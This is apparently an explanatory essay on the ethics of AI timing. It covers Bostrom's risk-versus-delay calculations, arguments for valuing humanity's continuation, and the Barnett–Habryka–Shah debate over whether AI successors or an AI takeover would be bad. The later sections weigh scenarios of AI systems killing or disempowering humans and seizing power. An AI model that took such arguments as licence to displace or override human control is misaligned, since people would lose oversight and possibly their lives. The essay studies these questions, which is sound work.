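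The last row reflects a common aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept the same bet with slightly better than a 60% chance of winning. Plenty of people would probably refuse that too, in which case the best wait for them would be longer than the table shows.

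The risk remains high even after the longer waits. In the middle column of the last row, people wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. In the right-hand column, they launch with a 48% chance, because safety improves so slowly that most of them would die before the risk fell much lower.

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace, however. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls at 5% a year until the system is ready, then at an annual rate of 70% for a few months, and then at 25% a year for another year. The best plan is to finish the system and then pause for 1.3 years before releasing it widely. If people could also choose when to finish it, the best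 plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years, releasing it five years earlier.

### Whose lives are at stake

People differ widely from the average in how long they should want to wait. By the timing formula, an 85-year-old with six years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to about 61%, if the risk is falling by a tenth each year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. An early launch would barely lower her death rate, and she could wait decades before ageing made the delay dangerous.

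Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and the old and ill are also less able to wait for better odds. One could object that the old have already had their share of life. If a life were complete at about 70, centuries more would add little, and the young would have the strongest claim not to die early. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date considerably later, but he doubts that a life is complete at 70. People tire of old age partly because of pain and loneliness, and he is imagining old people restored to youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent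 health.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, doubted that he was representing everyone alive. One said the paper took the stance of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That is unfair to the part of the paper about conflicts between age groups, which also discusses people's love for their relatives. Bostrom thinks this roughly balances out, because grandparents want a safe future for their grandchildren, who want their grandparents to live. But the criticism is partly fair to the tables, which assume that everyone has the same yearly chance of dying.

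A constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan only by putting too many deaths early and too few late. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would probably be several years longer with death rates that varied realistically by age.

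The formulas also assume that everyone who survives gets the new medicine. If only a tenth of people received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77%, though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. The paper sets aside most questions about who would share in the gains, including whether the country that builds superintelligence would benefit more than others.

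### Living longer without superintelligence

The surgery comparison works only if the patient has no better treatment to wait for. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, made without superintelligence, could justify a much longer delay. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

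One set of his calculations assumes that the system is ready today and that launching it now carries a 50% risk, which makes the best pause 1.3 years. If death rates had already fallen to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if people discounted the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Readers objected that this was a strange thing to omit from a paper with eight scenarios for the pace of safety research. Their objection is fair, because someone who expects to benefit from ordinary medical progress in the next 30 years has much less reason to gamble. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late. He added that if people could somehow become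 safe individually and collectively, this perspective would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" of AI development. That is a large concession, although he also warned that war or an engineered pandemic could strike during a long wait.

Another reader calculated how much a longer wait would reduce life expectancy. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the simplest timing model is eight months, which gives people an average of 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years would lower that by a tenth, to about 1,008 years, but would also cut the chance of killing everyone from 19% to 6%. So a person who cares even modestly about anything besides their own lifespan could reasonably choose the longer wait.

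The models also leave out futures that are worse than death. Several readers worried that a small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Someone who expected centuries of servitude would want a longer delay than the tables suggest. That outcome matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, because people alive today could be among those who suffer it.

### Häggström on consent

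The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today and measures mainly their well-being, though many of them also care about other things. He, for example, cares about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the paper's tables for the chance to live to 1,000. If Bostrom's supporters answered that people are confused about what they want, he would call that paternalism.

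His strongest complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks anyone building superintelligence should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient commits an assault even if the operation would have raised the patient's life expectancy. People who object to superintelligence would be subjected to it along with everyone else.

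Häggström observes that immediate launch is sometimes the best option in the tables even at a risk of 95%, which is true only when waiting makes the system no safer. If the risk started at 95% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait in the same table would be 15.5 years. His claim that the paper mostly favours speed, particularly in the years before a system is ready, is better supported.

Bostrom had answered some similar complaints on LessWrong. He said that although a patient makes the final decision about surgery, someone can still analyse the risks to inform that decision. He thought the same was true of AI, whoever ought to decide, and that the real decision was unlikely to come from an ideally legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a government or company may act on the answer without asking the people whose lives it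 would be risking.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. Here the bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Bostrom does include the disclaimer that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he also writes, without that qualification, that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. When the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing.

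## The view that humanity's continuation matters in its own right

Most people would mind if humanity died out through painless infertility, but few would explain why by adding up the happiness of future generations. Part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Someone who values the Welsh language wants it to survive, usually without counting how many happy Welsh speakers there will be. A person can want humanity to last in the same way, without accepting the total view or having any opinion about how many people the future could hold.

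### Scheffler's doomsday and infertile worlds

*The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012), a pair of lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, opens with a thought experiment in which you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. (By "afterlife" the philosopher Samuel Scheffler means that other people live on after us.) The asteroid wouldn't shorten your life, yet he thinks few people would be indifferent to it. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that we would first weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and oppression to decide whether the news was good or bad.

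The news would also affect how we lived. A cancer researcher today may happily work towards a cure she doesn't expect to live to see. If she knew about the asteroid, she would have much less reason to carry on, because the cure would probably never come, and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. So the prospect of everyone else's death makes her work seem pointless in a way that the prospect of her own doesn't. Scheffler thinks the same is true of reforming institutions, keeping up a tradition and having children.

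The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, which alone might explain our horror. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. The infertility shortens nobody's life, but people grow apathetic even about music, food and sex. Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on others living after us. He allows for exceptions, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship.

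Scheffler bases the conjecture on imagination and a novel, and he openly stipulates it. He considers other explanations for the despair. One is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age, but he thinks people would still see the infertility as a catastrophe if robots could care for them. Another is that the despair comes from disappointed expectations, in which case people who had always known they were the last might cope as well as we cope with mortality. Scheffler replies that they would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. This is less convincing than his reply about robots, because people adapt to a great deal and no generation has ever grown up knowing it would be the last.

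Scheffler's boldest conclusion is that, in certain respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. He reaches it by comparing the infertile world with ours. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and we don't treat that as an emergency. The only difference infertility would make is that no new people would be born, yet it would be a global emergency. The philosopher Hiller calls this reasoning fallacious. One reason to doubt it is that we have had all our lives to get used to our own mortality and can't do much about it, so our calm is a poor measure of how much we want to live. If people had to choose between their own lives and the births of strangers, many who would despair in the infertile world might still save themselves. But the claim that many of our projects would lose their point if no one came after us doesn't depend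 on this comparison.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives four kinds of reasons for wanting the chain of generations to continue. Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself. Reasons of interest come from the fact that our own lives go better when what we do has a point. Reasons of valuation come from the things we value, such as music or science, which will last only if someone carries them on. Reasons of reciprocity come from the fact that later generations depend on us and we depend on them in the ways just described. Greaves, reviewing the book, writes that Scheffler mainly objects to the broadly utilitarian account's picture of motivation, in which people care about the future out of duty and sympathy.

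### Frick on humanity as an end

Scheffler's argument is mostly about what people actually care about. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick asks what moral reason we have to keep humanity going. One answer is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Frick contrasts this with the idea that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to human capacities for language, rational thought, moral concern, art and science. On this view, the right response to something with final value is to protect and sustain it, which for humanity means helping it survive "in a flourishing state".

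Frick's account avoids an odd implication of the happy-lives answer. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived at the same time and then died out, or the same number lived one generation after another for millions of years. Frick observes that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. An admirer of the Great Sphinx wants it to survive but needn't want a second one.

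The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who came up with the Sphinx example, objects in *‘Humanity’* that humans differ from the Sphinx because they die. We can cherish individual humans without creating any more of them, but humanity will then end. To cherish humanity as a whole, we have to keep creating people, much as preserving a forest means planting trees. However, the forest comparison seems to help Frick, because preserving a forest requires replacing the trees that die but doesn't require making the forest bigger.

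Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* places Frick and the philosopher G. A. Cohen among those who stress conserving valuable things that already exist. People who think this way don't treat such things as interchangeable. They would object to felling an ancient wood even if someone promised to plant a slightly better one, and they could object to replacing humanity for the same reason.

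If humanity has value of its own, that value can conflict with people's welfare. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against views like Frick's partly on the grounds that such conflicts are inevitable. Suppose humanity could last another thousand years, with science and art still advancing, but only if most people in that time had lives slightly too painful to be worth living. Frick can answer the case of a world of pure misery by requiring that humanity flourish, but it is less clear what he should say about this one. Handfield expects our descendants to face a choice of this kind. He argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, but that the last generations' attachments and projects will still give them reasons to live on.

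### If people alive now want humanity to last

Someone who rejects Frick's claim about final value could still think humanity's future matters because living people want humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit raised this point in the 2026 debate about Bostrom's paper on AI timing. Ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. A view that considers only existing people still has to consider those wants, so even if the unborn lose nothing when humanity ends, everyone who wanted it to continue does.

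Whether this is a loss of well-being depends on what well-being is. Suppose a woman spends her life restoring a cathedral, and it burns down a week after her death. The fire did her no harm if well-being consists only of experiences, but it made her life go worse if well-being includes getting what one most wants. Bostrom's calculations measure the length and quality of people's lives, so they leave out this second kind of loss.

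Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but he left it to future work to account for the wish that the world not end. How much that wish would change his results depends on its strength. When he compares launching now with never launching, the highest risk worth taking is 97%. Suppose that humanity would survive if nobody launched, and that everyone valued its survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life. The limit would fall only to 94%, because the hoped-for gain is so large. If they valued it as much as 1,400 extra years, the limit would be 49%.

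Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks people's wish for humanity to continue is very strong. He is confident that almost any politician, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until the end. He doesn't claim that people care about future generations as much as about themselves, but he says caring less is very different from being indifferent, which is what Bostrom's model in effect assumes. Critics cited behaviour such as falling birth rates as evidence against his view, and Habryka cited rules such as those for storing nuclear waste in support of it.

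In a separate exchange with Barnett, Habryka gave two reasons for wanting humans in particular to inherit the future. One is that the next generation will share our genes and much of our culture, so it will probably care about many of the things we care about, while he thinks AI systems are much less likely to. The other is that people alive today inherited obligations from the past. Earlier generations left us institutions and contracts that were meant to outlast us, and we borrow from the people who come next. He concludes that we have no right to trade away the next generation's influence to AI systems. He thinks we owe much less to very distant generations, because we have few such dealings with them.

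Barnett replied that AI systems will also resemble us, because developers train them on human data. He compared valuing the species over the people in it to a nationalist's belief that the nation matters more than its citizens. The comparison fits someone who would sacrifice the living to preserve the species. But a person can want humanity to last without holding that view, just as they can love their country without ranking it above its citizens.

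### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

Someone can want humanity to last without thinking that ending it would wrong anyone. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns takes the contractualist view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, a wrong requires a person with a complaint, and people who never exist have no complaint. She concludes that extinction can be wrong because of the suffering, early death or psychological trauma it causes existing people, but not because of the missing births or the loss of civilisation. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see who would have a complaint.

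*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) notes that Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that preventing possible people from being born is not part of what makes extinction wrong, but that both think causing extinction would be wrong for other reasons. If Scheffler's conjecture is true, Finneron-Burns's reasons are much stronger. Anyone who secretly sterilised humanity would condemn billions of people to the despair James describes in *The Children of Men*, which is a serious wrong even if nobody dies early.

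That complaint, though, is about despair, which a drug could remove. Scheffler imagines one that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue. He thinks we wouldn't consider taking it as good as having a real future. If he is right, we care about something besides the trauma, even if losing it wrongs nobody. Similarly, if lightning burned down the last ancient forest, nobody would be wronged, but we could still think it a terrible loss.

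### Why the numbers matter so little

Scheffler argues that people need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, but not forever. He illustrates this with a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away.

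Ten million people living at any one time, each for 100 years, would add up to a billion lives over 10,000 years. On the total view, Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives would be ten million times better, if the lives were equally good. This view therefore implies that we should give up a guarantee of the smaller future for a one-in-a-million chance of the larger one, even if humanity would die out at once if the gamble failed. Someone who simply wants humanity to carry on would probably find that trade absurd, because the smaller future would be twice as long as history so far, with people to continue our projects throughout.

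The number of people does matter when it is very small. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but will never rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would be over, even though two humans were still alive. So on this view the value of the future rises steeply between a few survivors and a lasting civilisation, then levels off.

A total utilitarian could say that the levelling off is a mistake. Scheffler's explanation is open to this objection, because he suspects that people don't know how to think about billions of years, and a failure of imagination is a bad reason to ignore something. Frick gives a better reason, that cherishing humanity doesn't mean wanting as many people as possible.

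A concern that levels off can still be very strong. Suppose someone thinks the end of humanity would be as bad, over and above the deaths, as the deaths of *L* people alive today. In Parfit's comparison, the first step kills 7.92 billion people, and the second kills 80 million and ends humanity. The second step is worse if

80 million + *L* > 7.92 billion, so *L* > 7.84 billion.

This person could consider extinction uniquely bad without caring whether the future held a billion people or 10<sup>16</sup>.

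They would still disagree with the total view about policy. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. If *L* is eight billion, humanity's continuation adds the equivalent of another 8,000, whereas on the total view future lives add ten billion. Barnett has estimated that a ten-year AI delay would lead to about 680 million deaths that AI-enabled medicine could have prevented. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would be worth accepting only with *L* above 60 billion, about seven and a half times the number of people alive.

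### A happy century or two terrible years

Barnett's thought experiment seems to count against this view. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and different humans replace them. Humanity goes extinct only in the first scenario. Barnett suspects that most people would far prefer it anyway, and concludes that avoiding extinction is probably nowhere near the main thing people care about.

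He is very likely right about what people would choose. The choice shows that people wouldn't give up everything for humanity's continuation. But here eight billion people would each have to give up 98 good years, or 784 billion years in all. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so that is equivalent to almost 20 billion deaths, before counting the two years of misery. Someone who put *L* at ten billion would choose the happy century and still think extinction uniquely bad.

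The terrible scenario also leaves out most of what Scheffler and Habryka want from continuation. The replacements are nobody's children, and Barnett doesn't say whether they would know our languages or take up anything we had begun. Frick imagines a similar case, a series of human generations that each start from scratch without knowing the others existed. He says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In Barnett's happy scenario, anyone who wants intelligent life to go on may take some comfort in the aliens.

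A better test would ask people to sacrifice less, and to do it for their own descendants. People could choose between 100 good years followed by a painless end, and 95 good years after which their grandchildren carried on. Choosing the second would mean giving up 40 billion years of life, equivalent to a billion deaths, for the sake of humanity's future. Many people who chose the happy century over Barnett's terrible years might choose the second option here.

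### What would have to continue

How people who want humanity to continue would judge an AI takeover depends largely on what they mean by that. They might want human beings to survive, humans to stay in control, or human values and projects to last. An asteroid that killed everyone would end all three, but in other futures some could last without the others.

| Future | Humans survive | Humans stay in control | Human values and projects last |
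|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems make all the decisions and keep people comfortable | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| AI systems kill everyone, then carry on human science, art and morality | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems kill everyone and pursue goals that mean nothing to us | No | No | No |
| Humans stay in charge, but their descendants abandon everything we value | Yes | Yes | No |

Scheffler considers a case close to the second row, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears just as humans are dying out. He asks whether this would restore our confidence in our activities. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good to us as human survival. He also thinks people want humans to survive even though later generations will change in ways we wouldn't welcome, so the fourth row would not be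 a total loss to him.

In his later book, Scheffler says that people who care about humanity's survival want an unbroken line of generations, each causally linked to the next. In a blog post about this passage, Crocker (2021) argues that we would and should care about our successors even if their causal connection to us were very unfamiliar. If so, AI systems that grew out of human culture might count as successors. The philosopher Toby Ord also leaves room for this, since his definition of "humanity" would include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

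Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and says it would end if AI systems replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She raises the objection that if art and science are what make humans special, it shouldn't matter whether human bodies produce them. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that this may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but that it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

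Her definition and Scheffler's scenarios leave open how bad it would be for people to survive without control. A composer in the first row of the table would still have an audience after her death, and a cancer researcher could still hope for a cure, though AI systems would probably find it without her. Someone who had spent decades trying to make their country's laws fairer would have less reason to carry on, because people would no longer decide the laws. Whether that future counts as humanity continuing depends on whether one wanted people to exist in it or to shape it.

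## The view that the future need not be human to be good

On the total view, it matters whether humans or machines run the future only if this affects how much well-being there is. In 2025, Barnett argued that this undermines the usual case for delaying AI. That case combines Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs speed with the claim that delay would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Barnett objects that it treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike. His argument runs roughly as follows:

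1. On the total view, an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would be so bad mainly because nobody would live good lives afterwards.
2. If AI systems killed or disempowered humans, they would probably carry on civilisation and might spread it across the galaxy.
3. The total view counts equal amounts of well-being equally, whatever the species of those who have it.
4. So a takeover would destroy most of the future's value only if an AI civilisation had much less well-being than a human one.
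5. People who favour delay rarely argue that it would.

Barnett concludes that most of them are really relying on a wish to preserve the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, because AI systems might not be conscious, fill the future with suffering, or care less than humans do about creating good lives. But he complains that supporters of delay seldom defend any of these claims, and he suspects that more of them have written in favour of AI consciousness than against it.

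Even if that is true, it doesn't show what motivates them. People often leave out a premise because they think it is obvious. Many longtermists would also welcome a future full of simulated people, who would have no human genes. Barnett replied that they are still favouring a species, but have stretched the category to include digital copies of evolved minds. But a utilitarian has a reason to treat these copies differently from other AI systems. We know that humans have feelings, and a faithful copy of a human mind seems more likely to have them too than an AI system with an unfamiliar design.

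### What the charge of speciesism covers

*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Utilitarians in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer reject it, so they would say that a pig's pain matters as much as equally bad pain in a human. Anyone who accepts this would find it hard to discount an AI system's pain just because the system is made of silicon. But Barnett's comparison between an AI future and a human one depends on two more claims.

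| Claim | What bears on it | What someone who rejects it might think |
|---|---|---|
| Species makes no difference to how much a being's well-being counts | Moral argument | Human lives matter more because they are human |
| AI systems would have well-being | Theories of mind and research on AI systems | AI systems would act intelligently but feel nothing |
| They would create as much well-being as humans would | Evidence about what AI systems and humans would pursue | AI systems would have feelings but use most resources for other things |

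A person can accept the first claim and reject the others. Someone who gives a chicken's pain as much weight as a child's can still expect a planet of chickens to contain less well-being than a planet of people. Someone who thinks nationality is morally irrelevant can oppose an invasion because they expect the invaders to govern badly.

One can also prefer human descendants without ranking humans above AIs. One of Barnett's readers compared humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would lose anything by never existing, but the couple want a baby and would be worse off without one. Most people alive today want human descendants, while future AI systems don't exist yet and so have no preferences. So a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences, and who thinks a being loses nothing by never existing, could favour a human future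 for the sake of people alive now.

Another reader pointed out in response that if somebody will exist either way, it matters how well their lives go, so we still need to compare human lives with the AI systems' lives. Barnett answered that people alive now also want longer and healthier lives, which faster AI progress might give them.

### Replacement by the next generation

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone now alive dies and other people come to run the world. In his view, generational turnover ends the values of the people alive today but preserves the values of humanity across time, whereas replacement by AI systems might end both. But he doubts that this would be much worse from an impartial point of view, because in either case the people now alive lose everything and others take their place.

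The comparison with ordinary generational turnover is meant to be about what comes after the deaths, and it doesn't work for the deaths themselves. If the average person has 40 years left, a takeover that killed everyone tomorrow would take away 320 billion years of life that people would live under ordinary turnover. Barnett counts this loss as part of the harm to the living, which he has already conceded.

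Habryka's point that human children are more likely than AI systems to share our values is strongest here. Every generation struggles to pass on its values, and he accused Barnett of treating "total defeat" in that struggle as acceptable.

Barnett replies in part that developers train AI systems on human data. In the discussion of his 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he added that human values change a great deal too. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so a utilitarian can't assume that biology will pass it on.

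Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems share or serve human aims), replied that humans can be more likely to share values even if those values aren't innate. Human cultures differ, but all developed among people with similar bodies, needs and childhoods. Barnett asked him about three other successors: genetically engineered humans, people uploaded onto computers, and conscious aliens of human-level intelligence who move to Earth. Shah was broadly comfortable with the first two. The aliens worried him more, but they worried him less than unaligned AI in general because they wouldn't be superintelligent. His concern therefore depends on how much power the successors would have as well as how much they resemble us.

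The economist Robin Hanson makes a complaint similar to Barnett's. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of "othering" AI systems and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Parents would seem tyrannical if they tried to fix their great-grandchildren's opinions, but they do try to raise children who aren't cruel. Someone can want time to do the same with AI systems without wanting to control everything that comes later.

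### Shiller on stepping aside

Barnett defends a fairly modest claim about one argument for delay. The philosopher Derek Shiller had already gone much further in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which argues that humans should one day choose to die out so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the Earth's resources.

He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and bodies that decay.

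Shiller's moral premise, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He supports it with a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. If it would be wrong to warm the planet for our own modest gain, even though this left no particular person worse off, it must be wrong because we chose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. He argues that this gives us the same kind of reason to choose a higher level when we can.

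Resources are limited, so humans and artificial creatures would compete for them. Suppose the land and energy that support one human life with a well-being of 60 could instead support five artificial lives at 90 each. The switch would raise total well-being from 60 to 450. Shiller infers that the "good and decent thing" would be for humans to let artificial creatures replace them. He thinks it is about equally plausible that we should replace all the animals on Earth too, given how much wild animals suffer.

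Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. Each generation could instead be smaller than the last. Scheffler's conjecture suggests that the last people would despair, but Shiller answers that they would have their artificial offspring for company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher suggests that such beings could also make our lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after ours.

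Shiller considers three objections. The first is that hardship gives human life its depth. He replies that we could design creatures with the most beneficial amount of hardship, which is unlikely to be the amount evolution gave us. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be harder to repair an evolved body than to start afresh, and humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add valuable diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more diverse, and that a few small human communities could remain. Keeping those communities might satisfy someone who only wants the species to survive, but it would do little for someone who wants people to shape the future.

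Shiller's argument gives little support for accepting an AI takeover. He assumes that people choose what their successors will be like, that they choose well, and that nobody is forced out. A takeover would be forced on people, most likely by AI systems with goals nobody intended. Someone persuaded by Shiller would have good reason to wait until we could build the creatures he describes and tell whether they were conscious. He calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever tell, though he warns that this doubt leaves the moral question unanswered.

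### Good by whose standard

Some of Barnett's critics questioned what he meant by an impartial standard, arguing that an outcome has to be good according to somebody's values and ours are the only ones we have. One asked why he didn't count rocks and plants if he wanted to avoid arbitrary lines. Barnett replied that they have no well-being or preferences, which are what utilitarians care about. But deciding that only those things matter is also a value judgement. Barnett doesn't believe in objective moral truths, and he agrees that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view.

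He replies that "our values" could mean one person's values, the present generation's or the whole species', and that these often conflict. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether the arguments start to sound parochial.

If you judge the future by impartial well-being, happy AI systems meet your standard, even though a human came up with it. But if you also value human art, friendship or self-government for their own sake, you can judge an AI future worse without being mistaken. Barnett set out to show only that this reason isn't purely utilitarian.

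However, the critics also expect AI systems to pursue whatever they happen to care about. If that isn't well-being, the systems may not produce much of it, which should concern utilitarians.

### Whether AI systems would have good lives

Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not by what the mind is made of. On *global workspace theory*, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its processes at once, which a computer might do.

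Shah was less confident that AI systems would feel pleasure and pain. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to help it do both at once. In the usual method of training AI, a separate process adjusts the system after measuring how well it did, and the system never receives the score, so it may not need anything like pain. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something along these lines is right, which he called a very made-up number.

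Utilitarians who count satisfied preferences may not need to settle this. Barnett notes that most arguments for AI risk already assume that AI systems will have goals, so someone who worries about a takeover can't easily deny that these systems would want things. But a thermostat also pursues a goal in a loose sense, and few people think it has preferences that matter morally. It is an open question whether goal-directed behaviour is enough for a being to have such preferences.

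Even conscious AI systems might not have good lives. Another reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggested that an AI civilisation could spend far more time working than enjoying the results, and that fear and stress might be useful for motivating intelligent workers. If so, a larger AI population could make the future worse.

### Whether they would create as much well-being

The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes being able to suffer in a way that matters from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A happy tyrant's well-being counts, for example, but it would be a mistake to give him control of the world. Christiano thinks an AI system's preferences matter most for the long-run future, because they would determine what it did with everything it controlled.

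He has compared AI systems to corporations, imagining an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space in pursuit of profit. Barnett replies that odd goals can still bring satisfaction. He thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is morally no better than an AI system's desire for a paperclip, and that a utilitarian should be pleased if getting the paperclip makes the system happy.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of by-product would be a small part of the total. A computer used to run wonderful lives could produce far more well-being than the same computer running a factory, even if the factory's software enjoyed its work. The outcome therefore depends mostly on who would deliberately use resources to create good lives. He expects thoughtful humans, after long reflection, to be more likely than AI systems to do this in ways he would endorse.

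Barnett doubts that humans would do much of this, because few people are total utilitarians and birth rates are falling. He says people mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. He expects humans who kept control to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AI systems might be more interested in growing their population. His low opinion of human priorities is fair for the present, but Greenblatt was talking about people with much better minds and millions of years to think.

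Shah offered a simple model of why someone should prefer human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. If each set gets an equal share of the future, yours gets 1/1,000. If AI systems are in control instead, and hold *S* sets drawn at random from the million, the chance that yours is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a share of 1/*S*. Your expected share is then one in a million, whatever *S* is, so you should expect your values to get a share 1,000 times as large under human control.

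Barnett answers that utilitarian values are not random, because creating many good experiences is a simple idea that different kinds of mind might reach independently, as different civilisations built pyramids. Shah replies that humans probably reached it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AI systems may lack. Training on human writing would teach an AI system what utilitarians believe, but the system could understand those beliefs without holding them, just as a person can understand a religion without joining it.

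They may also have had different AI systems in mind. By "unaligned", Barnett meant AI systems that don't share people's exact preferences, much as an employee doesn't share all of an employer's. He expected developers to keep training them to be helpful and cooperative, and Shah said that in that case he might agree with Barnett and call it successful alignment. But most people who worry about a takeover aren't thinking of something like a cooperative employee. Another reader suggested that AI systems willing to seize power violently would tend to be among the less worthy successors. That seems right, because acting against the wishes of eight billion people would be some evidence that they cared little about others.

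### What follows from not knowing

Barnett thinks the evidence on this is so thin that utilitarians should suspend judgement. He argues that AI systems could turn out better or worse than humans, so there is no more reason to treat delay as the default than acceleration.

But being unsure which future is better is different from having reason to expect them to be equally good. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems would have no well-being, an AI future would have to be twice as good as a human one in the other half of cases to match it on average. Barnett can reply that it might be, since AI systems could be more numerous and use resources more efficiently. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument.

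Several readers saw the uncertainty as a reason to wait. If people keep control and later discover that AI systems would be excellent successors, they can still hand over control. AI systems that had seized power would be unlikely to give it back. Barnett objects that waiting itself favours human values, and that people would die in the meantime whom better medicine might have saved. The option to hand over later is also worth little if humans would never use it well. But on the total view, a delay of a few years matters very little, so even a modest chance that they would use it well counts in favour of waiting.

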